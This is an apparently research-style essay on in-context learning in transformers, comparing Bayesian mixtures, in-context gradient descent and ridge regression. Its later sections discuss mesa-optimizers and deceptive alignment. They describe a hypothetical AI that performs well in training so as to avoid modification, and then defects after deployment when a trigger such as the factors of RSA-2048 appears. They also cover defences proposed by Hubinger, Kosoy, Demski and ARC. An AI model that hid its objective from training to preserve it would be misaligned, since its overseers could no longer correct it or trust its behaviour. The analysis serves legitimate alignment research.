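The weight a depends on D and on how long the network has trained, through the trade-off between loss and complexity described in the previous section. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs.

On average across experiments with different network widths, context lengths and task sizes, the formula explained 97 percent of the variance in linear regression, agreed with the networks 92 percent of the time in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their forecasts for the urns. Wider networks shifted more readily towards memorising, as if complexity counted for less in them.

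In one respect these networks average rather than pick. But the weight a is the same for every context and position, whereas soft selection would update it after each symbol. The mixture bound doesn't hold for such a fixed blend. Suppose a = 0.9, the memorising forecast always gives the true symbol probability 1, and the generalising forecast always gives it probability 0. The blend then loses 0.105 nats at every step, or 105 nats over a thousand steps. A Bayesian mixture with the same starting weights would lose 0.105 nats at the first step and nothing after that.

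A fixed blend also never recovers if its main procedure starts to fail. Suppose the procedure with weight 0.9 begins to give the true symbol a probability of zero while the other gives it a probability of one. The blend then gives the true symbol a probability of 0.1 at every later step, so it loses 2.3 nats each time and 230 nats over a hundred steps. A mixture would lose 2.3 nats at the first step and nothing afterwards. This problem arises when a whole procedure fails. If just one of the memorised urns were deceptive, the memorising predictor would still reduce that urn's weight by Bayes' rule.

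The close fit doesn't prove that real networks have fixed weights. For most combinations of D and training time, one predictor dominates and a is close to 0 or 1, so a formula with changing weights might fit nearly as well. The comparison between forecasts and formula also uses sequences from the training tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues describe testing other sequences as an important next step. On training sequences the memorising predictor usually fits the context better, so a network doing soft selection should rely on it more as the context grows. It would therefore make sense to look for changing weights in networks near the crossover between the two predictors.

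Two strategies may also be too few. Wurgaft and colleagues cite earlier work by Core Francisco Park and others, who found four strategies in networks trained on a finite set of Markov chains. The strategies differ in whether the network retrieves a stored chain or infers the chain from the context, and in whether it uses the frequencies of single symbols or pairs. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their formula to extend to this case but haven't fitted it to these networks.

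The strategies may not be separate enough to have their own mixture weights. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network trained on a task that it could solve either from the context or from information stored in its parameters. After long training, it settled on a combination of the two strategies, which shared some circuitry and helped each other develop as well as competing. If two procedures share parts, a fault in a shared part can affect both forecasts, so giving more weight to the one with the better record would offer less protection than the formula suggests.

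Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found that a transformer used different mechanisms to predict items at different positions. They trained the 2.4-million-parameter network on several number series cut into segments and shuffled together, with a label at the start of each segment to show which series was resuming. To predict the first item after a label, the network used the label to recall the right series. From the second item on, it made little use of the label and mostly inferred the series from the numbers themselves, in a roughly Bayesian way. Pruning the network to the connections each prediction needed revealed completely distinct circuits. The ability to predict the second and later items also appeared much earlier in training.

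A similar gap appeared in a translation task with checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo, an open language model. OLMo could continue a translation before it could reliably start one, so the division isn't limited to artificial data.

In this network, the position after the label seems to determine which mechanism makes the forecast. This is a kind of selection, but it doesn't require a mechanism to have predicted well earlier in the context. The training data also created little pressure to learn such a requirement. Within each training sequence, a label always referred to the same series, and every series followed its own rule exactly, so the network never had to reduce either mechanism's influence because a reliable source had become unreliable.

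## The learned-optimizer account: what gradient descent in context guarantees

If a frozen network fits a model to its context, the guarantee it inherits depends on the fitting method. Ridge regression is a Bayesian mixture over linear rules, so a version of the mixture bound applies to it. A single step of gradient descent can incur thousands of times more loss on the same data. Small trained transformers approximate one or the other, depending on how many layers they have.

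### A gradient step in one attention layer

Suppose a prompt contains N pairs of an input x and a target y, followed by a new input whose target the network has to predict. A linear rule forecasts θ·x, the sum of the input's numbers weighted by the coefficients in θ. Its average squared error on the pairs, halved for convenience, is

L(θ) = (1/2N)·Σ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

At θ = 0 the gradient of L is −(1/N)·Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore gives θ = (η/N)·Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the forecast for a new input x becomes

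(η/N)·Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

An attention layer can compute this sum. Each token in the context supplies a key and a value, and the token that needs a forecast supplies a query. The layer multiplies each key by the query to get a score, then adds up the values, each weighted by its score. If the keys are the inputs xᵢ, the values are the targets yᵢ and the query is x, the result is the sum above. The layer's output weights can supply the factor η/N.

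For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2) and the new input is 3. The scores are 3, 6 and −3. Multiplying them by the targets gives 6, 24 and 6, which sum to 36. With η = 0.5 the factor is 1/6, so the forecast is 6, which is right because every target is twice its input. The layer has in effect fitted θ = 2, although it never computes θ explicitly and its weights have not changed.

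This construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022). It uses linear attention, which omits the softmax function that standard attention uses to make scores positive and sum to one. It also needs each input and its target in the same token, whereas they usually arrive separately. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens, the first layer appeared to learn to copy neighbouring tokens together, and the network then matched one gradient step instead of two.

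### From one step to ridge regression

The same layer can also update the examples by subtracting the new rule's prediction from each target. The next layer then fits the remaining error, so K layers can take K gradient descent steps.

Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the squared inputs sum to 4 in one direction and 1 in another. A step that removes all the error in the first direction removes only a quarter of it in the second, where 24 percent remains after five such steps. The trained networks did better. Their behaviour matched a variant in which each layer also multiplies the inputs by I − γXXᵀ, where X is the matrix of inputs. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. With γ = 0.1, the sums of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81, and the next step can remove 56 percent of the error in the second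 direction.

Ridge regression's forecast for a new input is

Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·z), where z = (XXᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹x

and 1/λ is the strength of its penalty on large coefficients. This is the one-step formula with z in place of x. A deep network can therefore use most of its layers to turn x into z and then take a single gradient step. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, prove that a linear transformer can do this, with an error that falls as the number of layers grows. (Their title refers to mesa-optimizers because training produces the inner optimizer.)

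### What the trained networks compute

In the 2022 experiments, each problem had ten examples, each with ten input numbers and a target from a linear rule newly drawn for that problem. A trained single layer had the same error on 10,000 new problems as one gradient step with the best fixed learning rate. Von Oswald and colleagues then compared the trained weights with the constructed ones. After correcting for scale, they could average the two sets without changing the loss.

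A match between weights is better evidence than a match between forecasts, because a layer with the construction's weights takes a gradient step on every context, including contexts that training never produced. Average losses can't establish this, which was a central difficulty for the latent-hypothesis account. But the algorithm the researchers identified so precisely is a single gradient step, which has no mixture bound.

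The evidence is less direct for deeper networks, which come closer to ridge regression. In 2023 experiments, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence. Many of the sequences came from systems in which each state is a fixed linear function of the previous one. One-layer networks again learned a gradient step almost exactly, starting from learned coefficients instead of zero. For deep linear networks, the researchers found a formula with 16 parameters per attention head in each layer that could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss. They couldn't match this formula exactly to their construction for ridge regression, so they looked for signs of the construction inside the network.

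They did this with probes, which are simple linear readouts trained on a layer's internal activity. The theory predicts that later layers contain better estimates of both the next item and the transformed input z. Both estimates did improve with depth and context length, though a probe can find information that later layers don't use. The error of standard transformers with three and seven attention layers also fell with context length almost exactly as the theory's algorithm predicted for three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict well, without fitting it to the networks' outputs, so the close match is evidence for the theory.

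The tasks were all synthetic and suited the method. The targets used in 2022 had no noise. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

Another of the 2023 experiments shows that a network can solve the wrong regression problem. Networks trained on sequences of states were later given prompts of separate input-target pairs. They treated every two neighbouring tokens as an example, so they also predicted each new input from the previous, unrelated target. Their error rose before it fell, as did the error of ordinary least squares applied to the same neighbouring tokens. A bound for least squares would cover this regression over all neighbouring tokens, rather than the intended regression from inputs to targets.

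### The bound for ridge regression

Suppose that each of the d coefficients in θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each target equals θ·x plus normal noise with variance 1. The Bayesian forecast then has the same mean as ridge regression with a penalty of strength 1. As with a coin of unknown bias, a bound survives even though no single rule has positive prior weight. If |x| never exceeds X, the mixture's total log loss on n examples exceeds that of any fixed θ by at most

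|θ|²/2 + (d/2)·ln(1 + nX²/d).

(For real-valued targets, log loss uses a probability density in place of a probability.)

The proof replaces the single rule θ with a distribution Q over similar rules. For any Q, the mixture's total loss is at most Q's average total loss plus the KL divergence of Q from the prior. Here Q is normal, with mean θ and variance s² in each coefficient. Its average total loss exceeds that of θ by at most s²nX²/2, and its divergence from the prior is ½(|θ|² + ds² − d − d·ln s²). Setting s² = 1/(1 + nX²/d) and adding this divergence to the increase in loss gives the bound. *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners* (2015) uses the same inequality for Q and credits the regret theorem for Gaussian priors to Kakade and Ng (2004).

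With ten coefficients, |θ|² = 10, X² = 10 and a thousand examples, the limit is 5 + 5·ln 1001, or about 39.5 nats, which is 0.04 nats per example. With 100,000 examples it rises to only 62.6 nats. The limit holds on every sequence, even if the targets don't come from a linear rule, although the best θ may then predict badly.

The bound applies to the full Bayesian forecast, both its mean and its variance, and the variance matters most early on. Suppose the first input has |x|² = 10 and the best rule correctly predicts a target of 10. The Bayesian forecast has mean 0 and variance 11, and it loses 5.7 nats more than that rule. A forecaster with the same mean but a fixed variance of 1 loses 50 nats more than the rule, which already exceeds the bound for a thousand examples. The networks in both sets of experiments gave only point forecasts, and to inherit the log-loss bound they would also have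 to express the right amount of uncertainty. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) proves a separate bound on ridge regression's squared error, which may be more useful for such networks.

### Why one gradient step is not enough

A single gradient step with a fixed learning rate can predict very badly on very simple data. Suppose every input and every target is 1. In the 2023 construction, the attention layer sums the examples without dividing by their number, so its forecast after n examples is ηn. With η = 0.02, the forecast is 0.2 after ten examples, the correct value of 1 after fifty, and 20 after a thousand. Scored with a variance of 1, its total loss over the thousand examples is about 57,000 nats higher than that of the correct rule, whereas the excess loss of Bayesian ridge regression is at most 4.0 nats.

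Dividing by the number of examples fixes this problem, but the step still depends on the scale of the inputs. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a learning rate of 3 gives the right coefficient in a long context. If they are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the same learning rate gives a coefficient four times the correct one, however many examples there are. Extra steps at that rate would increase the error, since each step multiplies it by −3. Von Oswald and colleagues found this weakness in their 2022 experiments. When they widened the range of the inputs, the errors of the trained layer and of gradient descent rose quickly together.

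Online gradient descent does have guarantees that hold on every sequence. It updates θ after each example, using the gradient at its current value of θ. van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski (2018), in *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning*, give a bound which, for a fixed learning rate and a start at zero, becomes

excess loss ≤ |θ|²/(2η) + (η/2)·Σ|gₜ|²,

where gₜ is the gradient at step t. An attention layer that takes one full-batch step computes all its gradients at the starting point instead, so this theorem doesn't apply to it. The limit also depends on the size of the gradients, which for squared error grow with the learner's own mistakes. Even where the theorem applies, it can be much weaker than the Bayesian bound. If |θ|² = 10 and no gradient is longer than 10, the best fixed learning rate for a thousand examples gives a limit of 1,000 nats.

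### Bayes' rule as a form of gradient descent

Gradient descent can be exactly Bayesian if it adjusts the right quantities. Mirror descent is a generalisation of gradient descent that can measure the size of a step by something other than ordinary distance. Apply it to the weights of a mixture, and use the KL divergence as the measure. If the current weights are wᵢ and hypothesis i has just had a log loss of ℓᵢ, the new weights v are those that minimise

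Σ vᵢℓᵢ + (1/η)·KL(v‖w).

The first term favours hypotheses that predicted the latest symbol well, and the second discourages large changes. The minimum is at weights proportional to wᵢ·e^(−ηℓᵢ). The factor e^(−ℓᵢ) is the probability that hypothesis i gave to the symbol, so with η = 1 the update multiplies each weight by that probability and rescales, which is Bayes' rule.

This identity is well known in online learning, where the update is called "exponential weights". *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) calls the link with mirror descent central to the subject. A lemma by van der Hoeven and colleagues implies that for any learning rate η up to 1, the excess loss is at most ln(1/w)/η. For a true hypothesis with weight 2^(−20), lowering the learning rate from 1 to 0.5 raises the limit from 13.9 to 27.7 nats.

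A single full-batch step also gives exactly the Bayesian weights. The sum Σ vᵢℓᵢ is linear in the weights, so its gradient is the same everywhere. A network could therefore add up each hypothesis's losses over the whole context and take one mirror-descent step from the prior. With squared error, the gradient changes as θ changes, so this shortcut fails for the coefficients of a linear rule.

The choice of loss matters just as much. The update above uses each hypothesis's own log loss. If a learner instead descends the log loss of the mixture's combined forecast, the guarantee can fail. Suppose the fair coin and the "always tails" hypothesis start with equal weights, and the learner uses ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, moving the weights to the nearest valid ones after each step. The fair coin's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.167 after one tail and to zero after a second.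 If the next flip is heads, the loss is infinite. Under Bayes' rule, the fair coin would still have a weight of 0.2, and the loss on that flip would be 2.3 nats.

Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, prove that this kind of update can fail more generally. For any learning rate, whether the learner uses ordinary gradient descent or the entropy-based version, some sequence makes the excess loss grow almost in proportion to the sequence's length. They compare the learner with the best fixed blend of hypotheses, which is a harder standard than the best single hypothesis, and Bayes' rule doesn't meet it in general either. The coin example shows that ordinary gradient descent can also fail by the easier standard.

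Finding gradient descent inside a transformer wouldn't settle whether the transformer is Bayesian, because even ordinary gradient descent on θ has a partly Bayesian interpretation. Van der Hoeven and colleagues show that the coefficients it produces are the mean of an exponential-weights distribution that has a Gaussian prior and uses a linear approximation to each loss. That approximation discards the curvature of the squared error, which ridge regression uses to set how far it moves in each direction.

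### Linear rules cannot turn

Ridge regression is safe from deceptive hypotheses partly because its hypothesis class contains none. If two linear rules with ten coefficients agree on ten linearly independent inputs, they agree on every input. A false rule therefore can't match the true rule throughout a long, varied context and then diverge from it. This protection would weaken as the class became more expressive.

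Transformers can fit more than straight lines. One network in the 2022 experiments learned sine waves by first transforming its inputs and then fitting a linear rule to the results. Richer features like these can make turns possible again. For example, a feature could equal 0 for the first thousand examples and 1 after that. If the true rule ignores this feature, an otherwise identical rule that gives it a coefficient of 5 makes the same predictions for the first thousand examples and is off by 5 on every later one.

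Ridge regression that starts from zero would never adopt the false coefficient, because nothing in the first thousand examples supports it. But the one-layer networks in the 2023 experiments learned their starting coefficients from pretraining. If pretraining had set this one to 5, the network would make the false predictions when the feature switched on. How fast it recovers depends on the algorithm:

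- In the Bayesian version of ridge regression, the starting coefficient is the mean of the prior. The false coefficient adds at most 5²/2 + ½·ln(1 + m) nats to the limit, where m is the number of examples after the turn. For a thousand such examples, this is 16 nats.
- A network that takes one gradient step on the average error, with η = 1, gives the new examples very little influence. After ten of them it has corrected about 1 percent of the false coefficient, and after a thousand only half. Even if all its other coefficients stay right, it loses about 6,250 nats in the meantime.

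Both networks would have predicted equally well for the first thousand examples.

### Standard attention

The cleanest constructions use linear attention, while most language models use softmax. In their 2023 experiments, von Oswald and colleagues replaced the softmax layers of trained transformers with linear ones, one at a time. When the inputs had enough dimensions, every layer except the first behaved almost the same as its linear replacement. The exception fits the theory that the first layer copies neighbouring tokens together and needs softmax to do so.

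*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this similarity in long prompts. It proves that, for in-context linear regression, training can bring a softmax layer's average error as close as desired to the lowest achievable if the prompt is long enough. The result covers only the final forecast, averaged over tasks, so it doesn't bound the losses on earlier forecasts or the loss on a particular rare prompt.

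Classification is closer to what language models do, since they also choose among discrete options. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, gave one-layer networks labelled points on a sphere, typically a hundred points in five classes, and asked for the class of a new point. They prove that a softmax layer can take one step of kernel gradient descent, in which an example's influence depends on how close it is to the new point. The learning rate adapts to the context and is smaller when many examples lie near the new point. They report that trained networks use this solution, and that both the kernel and the adaptive learning rate help softmax attention outperform linear attention on hard versions of the task.

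The adaptive learning rate removes some of the problems of a fixed step, but it doesn't restore the mixture bound. In this construction, each class gets a score equal to a constant c times the share of attention on examples of that class, so the right class can never lead by more than c, however long the context is. With c = 5 and five classes, the network loses at least 0.027 nats on every forecast, even when the answer is obvious. Its total loss therefore grows without limit, by at least 27 nats per thousand forecasts. A Bayesian mixture that included the correct deterministic rule with positive weight would have a finite total loss.

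### Do language models do this?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results like those of 2022 give little evidence about real language models. Showing that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent is much easier than showing that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. They point out that the networks in the early experiments trained on prompts of regression examples, whereas language models train on text. The 2023 experiments address part of this objection, because those networks trained only on next-item prediction, but their sequences were still synthetic.

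They also examined the weights of Meta's LLaMA-7B language model. In its simplest form at that size, the 2022 construction would make more than 99.99 percent of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues had noted, only certain products of the matrices need to match the construction, and many pairs of dense matrices have the same product as a sparse pair.

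Another objection is that the layer needs the number of examples, N, to apply the factor η/N. The 2023 construction drops the division by N, but then a fixed learning rate works only for some context lengths, as the example with inputs of 1 showed.

The behavioural comparison is harder to explain away. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B up to eight worked examples in its prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent and tested it without examples in the prompt. They tried updating the whole model, and also just one matrix in a single layer, where they guessed an inner model might be. Prompting and fine-tuning produced clearly different probabilities for the next token. The ten most probable tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On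 a news-classification task, its accuracy was 42 percent with eight examples. With 512, it reached 69 percent, roughly what prompting achieved with only a few.

These results count strongly against the claim that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model. They count less against the claim that an inner optimizer fits some small model, because fine-tuning a chosen matrix need not resemble what that optimizer does. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all possible inner models, and that a claim covering every pretrained model and every task may be too strong to be a fair target.

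Their last argument is that full-batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever order the examples come in, but LLaMA-7B's forecasts changed considerably when the researchers shuffled eight examples into ten different orders. The forecasts varied more than those of models fine-tuned with methods that process examples one at a time, whose results do depend on order. This rules out exact full-batch gradient descent over the prompt's examples, but not every inner optimizer, because each token in a language model can attend only to earlier ones, and von Oswald and colleagues note that stacking their one-step layers under this restriction gives a different, biased algorithm.

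The same argument applies to the simplest Bayesian account. If, under every hypothesis, the examples are independent draws from one source, Bayes' rule gives the same weights whatever their order, because it multiplies the same probabilities. A mixture can depend on order only if some of its hypotheses do, for instance because they allow the source to change. In Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments, the models gave less weight to older flips, so they also departed from the order-independent rule.

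## Whether in-context gradient descent is a mesa-optimizer that could deceive

In-context gradient descent counts as a mesa-optimizer only on a generous reading of the usual definition. A least-squares fit to the context can't itself be deceptive, because its objective covers only that context. A network that contains such a fit could still be deceptive for other reasons, and the mixture bound would not protect against that even if the network computed an exact Bayesian average instead.

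### The 2019 definition, clause by clause

The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans, strategies or similar elements for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets this definition. Its "mesa-objective" is the objective it uses in its search, and the "base objective" is the one that training uses to select the model.

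By definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. A model's weights are therefore more important evidence here than its forecasts, so the single attention layer whose weights matched a gradient step is a good test case.

Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers because these algorithms search through parameters and improve them, so gradient descent in general qualifies. Here the search space would be the possible coefficients of a linear rule. But one layer takes one step from a fixed starting point and never tries a second candidate. Its output is a sum of the earlier targets, each weighted by how well its input matches the new input, and a programmer could write down that sum without thinking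 of it as a search.

It is also unclear whether the layer represents its objective explicitly. It never computes the squared error. Its formula follows from the gradient of that error at the starting point, but the formula alone doesn't show that origin. Networks that take several steps come closer to representing the objective, because after each step the tokens hold the remaining errors, which the next layer uses. Squaring and averaging these errors would give the objective, but no layer needs to do so.

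The clause about scoring high holds only when the learning rate suits the inputs, as the earlier examples of single gradient steps showed.

A fixed number of steps shouldn't disqualify a system from being a mesa-optimizer. A chess program that always looks four moves ahead is still searching, and a network with a fixed number of layers can only run a limited number of steps. A single step is barely a search, though, and the definition doesn't set a minimum.

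A closed-form solution is harder to classify. Von Oswald and colleagues designed an attention layer, the "mesa-layer", that solves ridge regression exactly. It keeps a running matrix inverse and updates it by a fixed formula as each token arrives. The resulting coefficients are the best of infinitely many possible sets, but the layer never compares any two sets. A linear transformer built by their other construction would need infinitely many layers to reach the same answer. If search requires passing through candidates, a deep network that approaches the solution step by step might be an optimizer while the mesa-layer is not, even though their forecasts are almost identical.

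That difference can't matter much for safety, since two predictors that give the same forecasts on every context do the same harm. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a general, precise definition of an optimizer. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 forum post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski calls "internal search" too vague for formal work and lists alternatives. One of them ignores the mechanism, so it doesn't matter whether a matrix inverse is a search. It treats a harmful turn as a failure to generalise from training to use, possibly with more weight on errors at important moments.

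### Two uses of the word

Von Oswald and colleagues take the term "mesa-optimizer" from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper, but they apply it to a mechanism that spans several layers of a network and use it "to emphasize that it is acquired through training". For Hubinger and colleagues, the mesa-optimizer is the whole network, and they warn against reading the word as "subsystem" or "subagent". Evidence that training produced gradient steps inside a transformer therefore supports calling in-context gradient descent a mesa-optimizer in von Oswald and colleagues' sense, but it doesn't show that the transformer as a whole is searching for anything.

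The mesa-layer shows how far the two uses can diverge. Its designers built in the least-squares solver. Training chooses only the keys, values and queries, which determine what the solver fits, and the strength of the penalty. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "hard-coded optimization", in which the designers supply the search and training supplies the objective. They suggest that it could reduce the benefit of learning another optimizer.

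*Institutional AI* (2026) makes conflict part of the definition, describing mesa-optimizers as pursuing objectives that diverge from the training goals. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) stays closer to the 2019 sense, in which the learned objective is not guaranteed to match the training objective, and also applies it to next-word prediction. If a network trained to minimise squared error performs an in-context regression that also minimises squared error, that regression could be a mesa-optimizer in the second sense but not in the first.

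The objectives can diverge without deception. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may instead learn to seek red things, and then it will walk past blue doors to reach other red objects. They call this pseudo-alignment, meaning that the two objectives agree on the training data but not everywhere. Von Oswald and colleagues' networks made a similar mistake when they fitted every pair of neighbouring tokens instead of the intended pairs, and the mistake was immediately visible as rising error.

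### What deception would require

In deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimizer with a different objective performs well on the base objective so that training won't modify it. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many of five episodes as possible. Only the first two episodes are training. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. Going to A in both training episodes preserves its objective, so it can reach B in the remaining three.

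They propose three conditions that such a system has to meet:

1. Its objective extends across parameter updates.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some model of that objective.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

The objective of a least-squares fit doesn't extend across weight updates. It is the squared error on pairs already in the context, perhaps with a penalty on large coefficients, so nothing that happens in another context, before or after an update, can change it. The fitted coefficients exist only in the network's activity while it reads that context. Even when a language model generates its own text and each forecast can affect later tokens, the fit only minimizes this objective on the pairs it has and doesn't select forecasts for their later effects.

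Hubinger and colleagues say that an optimizer without this reach will "always defect", that is, pursue its own objective both during and after training. A least-squares fit would therefore minimise squared error on every context. If this led to bad forecasts on the training sequences, it would raise the training loss, and gradient descent would tend to change the mechanism. Bad forecasts on other sequences could persist, as with the neighbouring tokens, but only because training did not include those sequences.

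Deception requires a system to represent the base objective, the objective used in training, as a fact about the world. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this from building the base objective into the system's own objective. A least-squares fit with ten coefficients has, at most, the built-in version. It uses squared error, as training does, but its coefficients only relate inputs to targets, and none of them describes a training process.

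**An expected end to modification.** Hubinger and colleagues think a Bayesian reasoner could quite easily come to expect this, since its prior should give some probability to a given fact ceasing to be true. A class of fixed linear rules contains no hypothesis about training or when it will stop. An extra input that changes after the thousandth example could make a linear rule's forecasts change there, but this would not be an expectation about updates to the network.

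The fit therefore fails all three conditions for deception, and failing any one would rule it out. The rest of the network doesn't necessarily fail them. If a language model is trained on a large part of the internet, its training data includes a lot of text about how developers train language models, and parts of the network outside the fit could use that information.

### The argument that a learned optimizer has no mixture protection

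*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* points out a close parallel between deceptive hypotheses in Solomonoff's prior and mesa-optimizers found by gradient descent. In both cases, an algorithm's built-in leanings might favour a power-seeking agent that predicts the training data correctly in order to survive, and turns after deployment. It would be natural to hope that the mixture bound covers both. The argument that it doesn't has three premises:

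1. The bound limits the damage from a deceptive candidate because its rivals keep some weight inside the average.
2. Training returns one network, not a weighted average of networks.
3. Once that network is frozen, no rival network has any weight in its forecasts.

It follows that the bound places no limit on what the network's own objective can do.

The premise about rivals is slightly too strong, because the proof needs only dominance, which a predictor can have without being an average. If a single network gave every sequence at least 2^(−20) times its true probability, its total excess loss could never exceed 13.9 nats, whatever its objective. It could still cause one disaster, but it couldn't keep predicting falsely. For example, if every true symbol is certain and the network starts giving each one a probability of 1 percent, it loses 4.6 nats per symbol and exceeds the limit on the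 fourth.

So the argument must also claim that training doesn't secure dominance by some other means. This claim seems right, because low average loss puts almost no constraint on a network's behavior on rare sequences, and a deceptive network could behave well until it receives a sequence that training can't contain. The standard example uses RSA-2048, a published number that is extremely hard to factor. Nobody can put its factors into the training data without first finding them, but a network that later receives them as input could check them with one multiplication.

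### Training as the selection of one network

The premise that training returns one network is true of a single ordinary training run. In the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano compared searching for a neural network with searching for the single most probable hypothesis. Similarly, in 2005 Poland and Hutter described fitting a neural network with suitable regularization (a penalty that discourages overfitting) as a search for the hypothesis that minimises description length plus loss. "After that, only this model is used for prediction," they wrote.

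The comparison works because maximising prior weight times probability is the same as minimising

−ln(prior weight) − ln(probability of the data).

The first term corresponds to the regularization penalty, or to the training method's bias towards some networks over others. The second is the training loss. The match is only approximate, because gradient descent may stop at a network that is easy to reach rather than at the global minimum.

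Even this comparison overstates the frozen network's safety. Suppose an honest network and a deceptive one fit the training data equally well, but the training method favours the deceptive one by 100 nats. Once deployed, the deceptive network starts assigning each true symbol a probability of 0.01, while the honest one would have assigned it a probability of 1. The table compares three ways of using the two networks.

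| Predictor | What happens after the turn |
|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture of both networks | The honest network has most of the weight after 22 symbols |
| Most probable network, chosen again after each symbol | Switches to the honest network after 22 symbols |
| Deceptive network, frozen | Never switches |

Poland and Hutter's error bound for predicting with a single favourite hypothesis, which grows as 1/w, assumes that the predictor chooses its favourite again after every symbol. A frozen network doesn't choose again, so it lacks even this guarantee, which is much weaker than the mixture bound. Its developers can notice the failure and retrain or replace it, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine how quickly they do so.

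Developers could also train several networks and require them to agree. Vanessa Kosoy suggested in the same thread that training from different random starting points might give something like the most probable few networks. Hubinger replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, and that this tendency probably increases with size. Demski estimates that if a training method has a 10 percent chance of producing a safe network, developers would need about ten networks for a good chance of including a safe one. If the chances were independent, ten networks would include a safe one 65 percent of the time, and developers would need 44 to reach 99 percent. But he thinks the chances are probably almost entirely correlated, since the uncertainty is mostly about whether the method works at all. In that case, even a thousand networks could all be unsafe.

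### Rivals inside the network

The premise about frozen networks is compatible with the latent-hypothesis account. In that account, the weighted rivals inside the network are explanations of the context, not other networks.

Suppose a network computes the exact mixture's forecast on every input and outputs it until a certain passage appears, then outputs something false. Its internal weights on the hypotheses can remain correct throughout, and any deceptive hypothesis in the mixture loses weight as usual. The bound still holds for the forecast the network computes, but it doesn't cover what the network outputs after the passage.

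A network could have the same exception however it learns from context. It could choose the best of ten procedures, or take seven gradient steps, and then ignore the result when the passage appears. The three accounts describe what a frozen network computes from its context, but none explains which network training will select, so the gap is the same under all three.

In-context gradient descent is therefore no more vulnerable to a deceptive network than in-context Bayesian averaging is. Mixture bounds don't protect against the network's own objective, if it has one, whether or not anyone would call the network an optimizer.

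### Guarantees for a single network

Exceptions of this kind might be unlikely if, as Cohen argued, deceptive models are more complex than honest ones. Demski doubts that anyone can prove this, because a short piece of added code might turn any hypothesis into a treacherous one, and the difference in length would then be too small to rely on. He regards the missing argument as the central problem, because researchers know hardly anything about how the training objective relates to any objective a trained network might have.

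Hubinger went further in the 2021 thread and offered a toy model in which simplicity favours deception. Two agents use the same planning method and differ only in their goals, so the one with the simpler goal is simpler overall. A deceptive agent can perform well in training with almost any goal, including a very simple one, while an honest agent needs the full intended goal, which may be complicated. This argument is weak for in-context regression, because squared error is already about as simple as objectives get. It is stronger when the intended goal is to act as people would want.

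Kosoy proposed a way to get a guarantee for a single network without using a mixture. Developers would train it on synthetic environments drawn from a simplicity prior, with no access to the real world. If the real environment were another draw from that prior, the network couldn't distinguish deployment from training. Testing it in n environments, each for as long as it would later be deployed, could then reduce the chance of failure to roughly 1/n.

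Hubinger objected that this handles random failures but not those that depend on a trigger. A competitive system would need text from the internet, which could reveal what year it was or whether anyone had factored RSA-2048. Kosoy answered that he was denying her assumption that the real environment comes from the prior, and that Cohen's result makes a similar assumption.

Her reply is fair, but the guarantee is also weaker than 1/n suggests. A failure rate of 1/n across the whole prior allows a rate of up to 1/(nw) in one environment with weight w. If w = 2^(−20) and n is a million test environments, this bound is above 1, so it gives no limit. A bound on average loss likewise allows high loss on rare sources.

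The research organisation ARC is pursuing another approach that does not require observing a failure first. It hopes to estimate from a network's weights how often the network would fail catastrophically, and then train the network to lower that estimate. The estimate would apply to the specific network that training produced. ARC still needs general methods for making these estimates.

### Searching over programs or plans

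A richer learned optimizer might search over programs that could have produced the context, rather than over coefficients. It would fit the 2019 definition much better than a single gradient step does. Its candidates could also include programs that predict correctly for a thousand tokens and then start mispredicting, or that simulate an agent with reasons to do so. It would then matter a great deal whether the search averaged its candidates or kept only the best one, as it does when a network chooses among learning procedures.

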